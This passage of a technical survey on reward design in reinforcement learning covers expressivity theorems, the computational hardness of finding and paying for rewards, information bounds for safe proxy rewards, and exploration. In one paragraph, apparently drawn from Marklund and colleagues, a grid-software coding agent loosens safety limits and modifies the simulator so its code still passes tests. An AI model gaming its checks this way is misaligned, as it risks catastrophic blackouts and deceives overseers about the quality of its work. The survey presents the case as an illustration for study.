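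1. *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* A designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence.* Mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
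4. *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They hold exactly when some score u exists such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. That score is what the history-based reward needs. The fifth axiom is new, and it allows the designer to replace that reward with a Markov one. In symbols, it requires

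$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,].$$

The two-room example violates this axiom. Let A be "press 2 on the right" and B be "press 1 on the right". The designer prefers A if the agent has just pressed 1 on the left, so the equation requires u(A) > u(B), but prefers B if the agent has just pressed 2 on the left, which requires u(B) > u(A). No u can satisfy both requirements. Memory solves the problem because "press 2 after pressing 1" and "press 2 after pressing 2" become different steps, which can earn different rewards.

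So a designer whose preferences break only the fifth axiom can still use a single reward, as long as it depends on enough of the past. Breaking independence or continuity is more serious, because the history-based reward relies on those axioms too. Zuo's claim fails for landscapes that break either one, however much time and energy the designer has.

Some critics object to the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who doubts that we can always compare virtues such as justice and mercy. If she is right, completeness fails, but this does little harm to reward design. A reward function that agrees with every comparison the designer does make is good enough, even if it ranks the remaining pairs arbitrarily. Another objection is that people's behaviour violates the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues answer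 that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. That is a fair answer about behaviour, but a designer's stated preferences can be inconsistent too. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match all three preferences.

### Several aims

Like Bowling and colleagues, Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank every policy correctly, because the learner may well not find the best one. They examine three groups of tasks that people might reasonably want an agent to do.

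In the first group, the designer has several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward function reproduces the resulting ranking of policies, so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes most other rules, such as judging a policy by its worst score, putting one reward strictly before another, counting how many targets the policy meets, or maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which showed that under certain conditions a group's welfare has to be a weighted sum of its members' welfare.

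Suppose a cleaning robot has three options. It can clean only floors, scoring 10 on floors and 0 on windows, clean only windows, scoring 0 and 10, or do both badly, scoring 4 on each. A designer who judges by the worst score prefers the last option. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with weight w on floors and 1 − w on windows, doing both always earns 4, and doing only the task with the larger weight earns at least 5, so no choice of w makes doing both the best option.

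A reward with memory works if the designer scores each history by the worse of its two totals, because that score is a function u(h) of the history, but it fails if the designer scores a policy by the worse of its two average totals. Suppose a robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to do only floors or only windows that day. It averages 5 on each total, so the designer ranks the coin toss above both doing only floors and doing only windows. No reward function can match this ranking, with or without memory, because it must give the coin toss a value halfway between the values of the two options.

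Bowling and colleagues describe a similar problem with constraints. An agent should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Option A earns 0.5 with a safety score of 0, and option B earns 1 with a safety score of −1, so A is better because B violates the constraint. Suppose each is mixed half and half with option C, which earns nothing and has a safety score of 1. The mixture with A earns 0.25 with a safety score of 0.5, and the mixture with B earns 0.5 with a safety score of 0. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, but the one with B earns more, so the preference reverses and independence fails.

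The designer can still get a particular policy, but ranking the other policies is difficult. If "do both badly" is a definite policy, penalizing every departure from it makes it the best.

### Risk

An ordinary agent maximises its average reward, so it prefers a 50% chance of 11 (and otherwise nothing), which averages 5.5, to a certain 5. Skalse and Abate observe that a designer might reasonably prefer the certain 5. Economists represent such caution by applying a function to the total reward that grows more slowly as the total rises, such as the square root. The certain option is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, or about 1.66.

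For a single choice, the designer can make the agent cautious by replacing the reward with its square root. This becomes a problem when rewards arrive over several steps. Two rewards of 5 total 10, and √10 is about 3.16, so the first should become about 2.24 and the second only 0.93. But a Markov reward function has to give the same reward for the same step each time, unless the state records how much the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general, assuming a discount factor of at least 0.5 and considering every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If two Markov rewards rank all these sequences in the same order, the total under one equals the total under the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. None of the standard formulas for caution has that form.

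Environments shaped like a tree, where the agent can reach each state by only one route, are an exception. There the state already records the history, so the designer can transform the total reward in any way. This confirms that the obstacle is a lack of memory. If the state includes the running total, a single reward function can represent this kind of caution.

Another kind of caution is harder to represent with a reward function. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who scores an agent by its average total minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest enlarging the state, which makes the right policy optimal but does not reproduce the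 designer's whole ranking. With a penalty of 10 times the variance, a certain 0 scores 0 and a certain 1 scores 1, while a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 10 × 0.25 = −2. No reward function can rank a toss below both of its possible results.

### Being able to return

The third group of tasks concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to return, but it must avoid states from which it couldn't.

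In any one known environment, an ordinary reward function can express this task, because the designer can work out which states are traps and penalize entering them. But which states are traps varies between environments. A storeroom is a trap if its door locks from the outside, but harmless if the door stays open. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward function expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment. They regard designing a reward for one environment as unsatisfactory because the designer would have to map the environment first, and people use reinforcement learning largely to avoid that.

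Abel and colleagues found a related problem with a simpler task. In one environment with two states, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In a second environment, the effects are swapped. The designer wants the agent to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, in both environments. If the reward depends only on the state, the first environment requires a higher reward for being in the first state, while the second requires a higher reward for being in the second state. Letting the reward also depend on the action solves this, because it can then penalise the wrong actions directly in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that this change would not solve the problem for some other tasks, and "be able to return" appears to be one of them.

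A reward function could express the modal task if it also depended on how the environment works. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns, alongside its main task, to estimate how easily it could get back to the start from each state. The main reward shrinks towards zero wherever that estimate is low. They did not implement or test the method. The reward would also be only as good as the agent's estimate, which is likely to be poor for states it has rarely visited.

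### More than one reward signal

If a single reward signal isn't enough, the designer could use several. According to Skalse and Abate, *Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply to the DeepMind paper, supported this mainly with qualitative arguments and evidence from biology. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a mathematical result for a setting where each signal has a minimum and a policy is acceptable if its expected total for every signal reaches that signal's minimum.

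Two signals are enough for the two rooms. Button 1 pays 0 on both, and button 2 pays 1 on the first signal and −1 on the second. The minimums are 2 and −8. At γ = 0.9, the four policies have these totals:

| Policy | First signal (at least 2) | Second signal (at least −8) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 then 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 then 2 | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| 2 then 1 | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
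| 2 then 2 | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that this approach can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided the designer does not try to separate policies that lead to the same behaviour. The approach may need as many signals as there are unacceptable policies, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The extra power in this example comes from replacing the instruction to get as much reward as possible with a pair of limits. The second signal is the first with its sign reversed, so the designer could have used one signal and required its total to lie between 2 and 8. The limits also allow policies that Miura's result does not consider. An agent that presses a random button in each room has totals of 5 and −5 and passes both tests, although it presses the same button twice about half the time.

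Another way to use several signals is to give them strict priorities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes an agent that compares policies on one number, such as safety, and uses a second, such as ordinary reward, only to break ties. This is called a *lexicographic* order. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but when it starts from a point where both routes are equally dangerous, it takes the one with the higher reward.

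Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom. They assume that some outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. A single reward cannot represent this in general. If the penalty for a disaster is a million and the agent can gain 1 by taking a risk, it should take any risk below one in a million. Raising the penalty to a billion only lowers the limit to one in a billion. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms always have a lexicographic representation, and Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to sequential decisions.

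In practice this failure may be less important than it looks. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. If that difference is one in a thousand, and the policies' ordinary rewards differ by at most 50, then any penalty above 50,000 puts them in the right order. The designer needs a separate safety signal only if that difference may be arbitrarily small, or if nobody knows how small it is. Strict priority also has a drawback, because a delivery robot that followed it literally would give up every delivery to reduce the chance of an accident by one in a trillion.

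All these proposals train a single policy on several signals, whereas in Byrnes's songbird, each of the two signals trains a separate part of the brain.

### Reward as a language for goals

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to sentences. In their view, the meaning of a reward function is the ranking of policies it produces, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the meaning unchanged. The question of whether a suitable reward function exists then becomes a question of which rankings can be expressed in the language of reward functions.

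Their account also makes it easier to see when a change to the reward is harmless. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours rewards herself for each day she runs faster than the day before. If she loses nothing for slowing down, her best policy is to keep alternating between slower and faster days. If she loses as much for getting slower as she gains for getting faster, she gains nothing from the cycle. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding rewards of roughly this form, which depend on the difference between a score for the new state and a score for the old one, leaves the best policy unchanged.

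Abel and Ho list about a dozen languages for goals, including rewards with constraints, risk-sensitive rewards, temporal logic and small programs that produce rewards. Most can express more than Markov reward can. Markov reward has remained the standard largely because an algorithm can easily compute the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Long-run average reward, one of the more expressive alternatives, is harder to compute than the usual discounted total.

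They also overstate the 2021 theorem, which claims only that some environments contain a set of policies that no Markov reward can express. Their informal restatement reads as if every finite environment contained one. An environment with one state and two buttons does not, because the designer can make the first button best, the second best, or both equally good, and those are the only possibilities. The smallest example that Abel and colleagues give has two states, because an instruction that links one state to another needs at least two.

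## How hard is it to find the right reward and pay for it?

If a designer can list the acceptable policies and describe the environment exactly, a computer can quickly find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. The problem is much harder when the reward can take only a few values, when changing it costs money, or when the designer doesn't know where the agent will act.

### Letting a computer find the reward

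Abel and colleagues solve the easy case with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the rewards, one for each action in each state. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another is therefore a linear constraint on the rewards.

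The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action in a single state. Comparing them with every unacceptable policy would take too long, since even 20 states with two actions each allow about a million policies. The algorithm requires every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy by at least ε, and chooses rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, it returns those rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward function works.

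Making every acceptable policy better than every fringe policy is enough to make it better than every unacceptable one, because we can always turn a policy into the best one by changing one action at a time, with each change an improvement. If we start from an acceptable policy, these changes can't lead to an unacceptable one, since the first unacceptable policy we reached would be in the fringe and therefore worse than the policy before it. The best policy is therefore acceptable. If we start from an unacceptable policy, the changes must pass through the fringe to reach the best policy, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy and is worse than every acceptable one.

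Take the two rooms from earlier, and suppose the designer wants only "1 then 2". The fringe consists of "2 then 2" and "1 then 1", so the constraints are

$$5.26\,(L_1 - L_2) \ge \varepsilon, \qquad 4.74\,(R_2 - R_1) \ge \varepsilon.$$

The rewards need limits, because otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. If they must lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is 1 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one, which gives ε = 4.74. The algorithm never checks "2 then 1", but that policy is worth 0, compared with 10 for the wanted policy. If the designer wants "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" to tie for best, the largest possible ε is 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward function works.

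The margin also gives some protection against an imperfect learner, because any policy less than ε short of the best is still acceptable.

With 20 states and two actions, each acceptable policy has at most 20 neighbours, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. But the time is polynomial in the length of the designer's list of policies, which can be very long. If each of 20 states has three buttons, "never press the red one" allows about a million policies. The algorithm would have to go through all of them, although a designer can see at once that penalizing the red button is enough.

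Abel and colleagues also tested a reward designed this way in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The reward made two very cautious policies the best ones. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and ended up with slightly different policies. They acknowledge that the designed reward should be expected to do better, since the designer had built the acceptable policies into it.

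### Rewards of 0 or 1

A linear program can set a reward to any number, but if every reward has to be 0 or 1, Abel and colleagues prove that finding rewards to match a given ranking of policies is *NP-hard*. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. In the puzzle, we set each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, such as "at least one of A, B and C is true". In the matching environment, the agent makes one choice and then lands in a random end state. Each variable has a "true" end state and a "false" one, and one action leads to either with equal probability. The designer ranks this action strictly between one that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1,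 so exactly one of the two end states must have a reward of 1. For the condition on A, B and C, another action leads to their three "true" states with equal probability. The designer ranks it above the action that always earns 0, so at least one of those states must have a reward of 1. Finding rewards that produce these rankings therefore solves the puzzle.

If rewards of 0.5 were allowed, we could give 0.5 to every variable's end states and match the whole ranking without solving anything. Pass-or-fail rewards are common in practice, for example when a program is rewarded only if it passes its tests. But the theorem is about the worst case, and few designers need to match a ranking as contrived as this one.

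### When the designer does not know the environment

If the agent might face any of several environments, the designer can put the constraints for all of them into one linear program. Solving it is fast if there are few environments, but a building with ten doors, each locked or unlocked, already gives 1,024 environments.

Each environment may also have a suitable reward function even though no single function suits them all. In the earlier example, where the actions had opposite effects in two environments, this problem arose only because the reward didn't depend on the action. But if the designer cares how the policies rank, it can arise even when the reward does depend on the action.

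Suppose the designer wants "1 then 2" to be best in the two rooms, and considers one wrong button equally bad in either room. If the agent starts on the left, its visits to the left room have more weight, so the penalty for a mistake there must be 0.9 times the penalty on the right. If it starts on the right, the penalty on the right must be smaller. No single pair of penalties meets both requirements. A designer who didn't mind a 10% difference could use equal penalties.

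Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will be in. This is usually true, because the designer usually wants a result, such as delivered post, and the actions that achieve it depend on details of the environment, such as which doors are locked. The exception is when the action the designer wants in each state is the same in every environment, because a penalty for all other actions then works everywhere.

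### Changing an existing reward cheaply

So far the designer has written the reward from scratch. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the agent already has a reward function, and the cost of changing it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This cost could represent incentives that someone has to pay, or an attacker's risk of being noticed.

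Suppose the agent makes a single choice between a forbidden action that earns 10 and a permitted one that earns 6, and the designer wants the permitted action to earn 1 more than the forbidden one. Cutting the forbidden action's reward to 5 moves the rewards a Euclidean distance of 5 from their original values. Cutting it to 7.5 and raising the permitted action's reward to 8.5 moves them only √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5. If the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, the designer can do this calculation separately for each state, which makes the whole problem easy.

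If actions do affect later states, the difficulty depends on what the designer wants. Earlier researchers found an efficient way to force one particular policy at the lowest cost, provided every policy visits every state. Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximation for the general case. But they prove that finding the lowest-cost change is NP-hard if the designer only wants the agent to avoid forbidden actions.

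This is surprising, because the second designer is less demanding. The problem is hard because the designer has to work out which of many permitted policies can be brought about at the lowest cost. A robot that passes 30 junctions with two permitted exits at each has about a billion permitted policies, and the cost of an exit at one junction can depend on the exits at the others. Even a rough answer is hard to find. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no fast method can guarantee a cost within a factor of the minimum that grows almost as quickly as the square root of the number of state–action pairs. For 10,000 pairs, that square root is 100.

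A designer who doesn't care about cost can choose any permitted policy and accept whatever cost is needed to make the agent follow it. So keeping an agent away from forbidden actions is not hard in itself, and the theorem is about finding a low-cost reward. For designers who want to limit the cost, Banihashem and colleagues propose searching through small changes to a policy, and they demonstrate this method in simulations. They also allow for an imprecise agent by requiring that every policy within a set distance of the best be permitted.

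### Spending a budget

Sometimes the agent has its own aims, and the designer can only add to its rewards. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation app whose owner wants drivers to explore less-used roads and can offer them coupons. The owner is the principal and the driver is the agent. The principal sets bonuses for particular actions in particular states, and the total can't exceed her budget.

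Suppose her budget is 10 and a driver is equally likely to come to any one of three junctions. At each junction he can take a detour that costs him something and is worth something to her:

| Detour | Cost to the driver | Worth to the principal | Worth per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 1.67 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

A bonus has to cover a detour's whole cost, so a bonus of 4.99 for detour B would achieve nothing. The principal can therefore do better than buying the best value first. If she offers 5 each for B and C, she gets detours worth 14. If she starts with A, the best value, she offers 6 and has 4 left, which isn't enough for B or C, so she gets detours worth 10. Each driver comes to only one of the junctions, so her expected gains per driver are a third of these, about 4.7 and 3.3.

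This is the *knapsack problem* of finding the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited space, which is NP-hard. The principal can check all eight combinations of three detours, but 50 detours have far too many combinations to check.

However, Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the principal can quickly get close to the best plan in two kinds of environment. In the first, chance may play a part, but the agent can reach each state by only one route, as in the example. If she spends 10% more than her budget, their algorithm guarantees her at least as much as the best plan within the original budget. A budget of 11 would guarantee her an expected value of at least 4.7. The running time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states.

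The algorithm works backwards from the last decisions and finds the best use of each possible budget, with budgets rounded to small units. It can do this because the smallest sufficient bonus leaves the agent exactly as well off as he was without it, so a bonus for a later action doesn't change the bonus he needs for an earlier one.

Their other algorithm is for environments without chance, where several routes may lead to the same state. In one example, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to him and 2 to the principal. Another is worth 7 to him and 3.5 to her, and a third is worth 6 to him and 5 to her. She can get him to take a route exactly when his loss is within her budget, so a budget of 1 gets her 3.5 and a budget of 2 gets her 5. Because there can be an enormous number of routes, the algorithm rounds all rewards and discards any route that is worse for one party and no better for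 the other. With five decisions and rewards rounded to the nearest hundredth, it needs at most 0.05 more than the budget, and the principal gets at most 0.05 less than the optimum. In 10,000 randomly generated environments, its average results lay between this guarantee and the optimum, which Ben-Porat and colleagues found by trying every route.

The principal has to know exactly what the agent wants, which is a bigger limitation than the computation. If she thinks detour B costs the driver 5 when it really costs him 5.10, she will offer too little and he won't take it. She could protect herself by offering more than she thinks necessary, but then her budget would cover fewer detours.

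### Paying for what happened earlier

In the warehouse example, the owner couldn't see whether her guard patrolled. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of problem over many steps. The principal commits in advance to a payment scheme, and sees which states the agent reaches but not what he does. The agent already knows the environment and the payment scheme and plans ahead, so despite the title, he isn't still learning.

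The best Markov payment scheme, in which pay depends only on the current situation, is NP-hard to find even approximately. If pay can also depend on the past, an algorithm can find a near-optimal scheme in polynomial time, and that scheme can be better for the principal than the best Markov one.

Suppose a courier makes two trips for an employer. On the first, she wants him to take the slower of two roads to the same depot, which takes extra time he values at £15. The second requires care that she can't observe, and the lowest pay that makes him take care leaves him £20 better off than if he refused the trip. If his pay for the second trip can't depend on which road he took, she has to pay him another £15 to take the slow one. If it can, she offers the second trip's pay only if he took the slow road. He would rather lose £15 than £20, so she pays nothing extra.

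Bollini and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the amount the agent can still expect to gain, so they don't have to search through all possible histories, which we might expect to be harder than searching through states. Their algorithm first finds a scheme that gives the agent almost enough reason to do as the principal wants, then adjusts it to give him enough, at a small loss to the principal.

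The rewards of 0 or 1 showed the same pattern. In both cases, allowing more kinds of reward makes a good one easier to find, because the reward no longer has to meet the restriction as well as fit the task.

### How many bits does a safe reward need?

If nobody knows how to do a task, such as curing a cancer, the designer can't list the acceptable policies and has to reward the outcome instead. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much such a reward has to convey about what the designer values.

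A reward is *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The *true reward* r\* scores each outcome from −1 to 1 by how much the designer values it. The agent maximises a proxy r̂, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. A very capable agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

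Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe relative to two values. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the most that the designer can expect from a policy with no information about its surroundings or about what anyone wants. An untrained humanoid robot has such a policy, so it falls over and lies there. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the most that the designer can expect when a superintelligent robot maximises a reward unrelated to what anyone wants. Such a robot might change the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is well below V₀. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward.

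They measure what the proxy conveys by the *mutual information* I(r\*; r̂), the number of bits of information that r̂ contains about r\*. A designer who communicates preferences in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Their first theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

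$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right),$$

where

$$D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, so D is about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome is possible in only one environment in a billion, the proxy has to contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about what the designer values, or about 290 megabytes. If that outcome is possible in only one environment in 10¹⁵, the minimum is about 290 terabytes.

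The factor 1/p appears because naming a good outcome helps only if the agent can reach it. The designer therefore has to list enough good outcomes that the agent can reach at least one of them wherever it is. If the agent can reach none of them, it chooses whichever attainable outcome ranks highest under the proxy, which may be terrible.

If an agent could bring about some outcome in every environment, p would be 1 and the bound would be only 2.3 bits. The designer's difficulty therefore comes from not knowing what the agent will be able to achieve. The agent's capability makes the gaps in the proxy dangerous, because a weak agent wouldn't find them.

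Marklund and colleagues illustrate such a gap with a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then modifies the simulator so its code still passes. Having fewer protective shutdowns makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer could patch this flaw after finding it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

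### Do the assumptions hold?

For this coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome, including every future prompt and log, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate is much too high by their own account of the formula, where D reflects the number of bits needed to pick out *some* good outcome. If one outcome in a million is good, that takes about 20 bits, however long a full description would be. The total could still be very large because of the number of outcomes in the plan.

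That number also depends on assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent. If a designer tells the agent that blacking out one town is bad, the agent learns nothing about blacking out the next town. In real preferences, the values of different outcomes are related, and people who train reward models rely on this.

A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. Suppose one group is "every home has power and nobody gets hurt", and a capable agent could achieve it in nine environments out of ten. The bound then falls to 2.6 bits.

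Marklund and colleagues reply that generalisation is unlikely to help this much, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none, so the group is no more attainable than a single outcome. This seems implausible for large groups. A particular log that is correct to the millisecond may be possible in only one environment in a billion, but in most others the agent could produce a different log that is just as good. If a group contains ten billion such outcomes, each attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one with probability above 99.99%.

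A safe reward may still take more than 2.6 bits, because the theorem only gives a minimum and assumes that the agent already knows the groups. The agent would therefore have to understand the concept "nobody gets hurt" in advance, including every borderline case that a capable agent might exploit. Conveying that concept could take most of the designer's effort. The theorem is a strong argument against rewards that list outcomes one by one, but whether rewards that use human concepts are also impractical depends on how well the agent shares those concepts, which the theorem doesn't address.

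The theorem covers only rewards for outcomes. It doesn't cover a reward for doing nothing, which takes very few bits to specify. Even a superintelligent agent given that reward would do nothing, leaving the designer no worse off. Training an agent to imitate people's actions also falls outside the theorem. But an agent that only does what people would do can't find a cure that people have missed, so Marklund and colleagues expect designers to keep using rewards for outcomes.

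### Holding the agent back

The remedy that Marklund and colleagues study most closely is to limit the agent's capability. They start with the best uninformed policies, which are harmless, and penalise the agent for moving away from them. The penalty has the same form as the one that keeps a language model close to its reference model. The agent then chooses each policy π with a probability proportional to

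$$P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)},$$

where P₀ is the starting distribution, f̂(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward, and λ measures how hard the agent optimises.

Suppose the starting distribution contains a million equally likely policies. One exploits a loophole and has a proxy reward of 10 and a true value of −1. About half of the others have a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0.4, and the rest have a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.6. At λ = 0, the agent picks uniformly at random, and the average true value is 0.5. At λ = 0.8, it picks the better half more often, and the average rises to about 0.54. At λ = 2, it picks the loophole 99% of the time, and the average falls to −0.99.

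Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above 0 give an expected true value higher than V₀, as long as some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Their proof uses a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise as the proxy, and shows that the first small amount of optimisation helps. It doesn't establish how large the benefit is or where to stop. A real proxy's errors may also be less convenient than random noise, for instance if human judges keep making the same mistake.

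Developers already limit optimisation by penalising distance from a starting model and by stopping training early. Both methods also limit how much good the agent can do. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the designer should keep updating the reward while the agent works. The designer could correct behaviour as it appears, and the agent could ask about outcomes whose value it is unsure of. Their theorems don't cover this approach because they assume a reward fixed in advance. It is an open question when this approach would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

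## Will the learner reach the rewarded behaviour, and how long will it take?

A reward function can rank every policy correctly and still have no effect if the learner never receives the rewards that matter. In small, well-behaved environments, theory guarantees that a learner with unlimited time will find the best policy. With limited time, the result depends mainly on how often the learner receives useful rewards and on its prior knowledge.

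### What unlimited time guarantees

*Q-learning* is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The entry estimates the discounted total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the learner updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

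The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard convergence theorem. If the world has finitely many states and actions, the table converges with probability 1 to the values of the best policy under three conditions:

- The rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
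- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the last condition. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so half of the learner's initial guess would stay in the estimate forever. A constant rate of 0.1 doesn't shrink at all. The latest reward always has a weight of 10%, so the estimate never settles if chance affects the rewards.

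The reward from earlier that pays 0 for the wanted action and −1 for any other stays within fixed limits. Q-learning will therefore eventually learn any policy that picks a single action in each state. The designer can even choose the final table. To make the entries converge to chosen values Q′, the reward should be

$$R(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q'(s',a')\right].$$

For example, if there is one state, γ is 0.9 and the two actions should end up with values of 10 and 4, the rewards are 10 − 9 = 1 and 4 − 9 = −5. So this kind of learner does reach the rewarded behaviour, given what Zuo calls "sufficient time".

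But no finite amount of training satisfies the second condition, and the theorem doesn't limit how long learning can take. An agent also can't keep trying an action that destroys it. The guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks either, because the theorem assumes a separate table entry for each action in each state. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update for one situation can change its behaviour in others.

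### Thirty presses in the right order

Researchers often use a *combination lock* to show how long learning can take. The agent has to press the correct one of two buttons at each of 30 steps. A wrong press ends the attempt, and the only reward comes when the lock opens.

An agent that presses at random succeeds on average once in 2³⁰ attempts, or about 1.07 billion. At 1,000 attempts a second, that takes 12 days, and a lock with 60 presses would take 37 million years. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this example to show that random exploration can be disastrous rather than merely inefficient. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains that if the table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the first complete success. Until then, the learner gets no better at opening the lock.

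The usual way of exploring can be even worse than pressing at random. Many learners choose the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Suppose such a learner presses the left button when the estimates tie, and half of the correct presses are on the right. It then presses the right button only 5% of the time, and its chance of opening the lock is about one in 7 × 10¹⁹.

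If the agent gets a reward for each correct press, it can repeat the presses it already knows and guess the next one. Finding each press takes two guesses on average, so the agent needs only about 60 guesses in all. Both rewards make the same sequence of presses best and differ only in how soon the agent gets evidence about each press.

The learner could also explore more systematically. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, point out that for methods that seek out rarely visited states, the amount of experience needed typically grows only polynomially with the number of states. If the learner can see how many presses it has got right, the lock has only about 30 states. A learner that always tries untested buttons makes at most one wrong press at each position, so it opens the lock within 31 attempts. But if the lock gives no sign of progress, no exploration method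 can do much better than trying the combinations one by one, which takes about half a billion attempts on average.

Designers often encourage exploration by giving the agent a bonus for rare or surprising observations. These bonuses are rewards too and can produce unwanted behaviour. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent can inspect it to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but this permanently turns off a display of random digits and colours. The agent can instead keep the display on, but the display shows nothing new about the machine.

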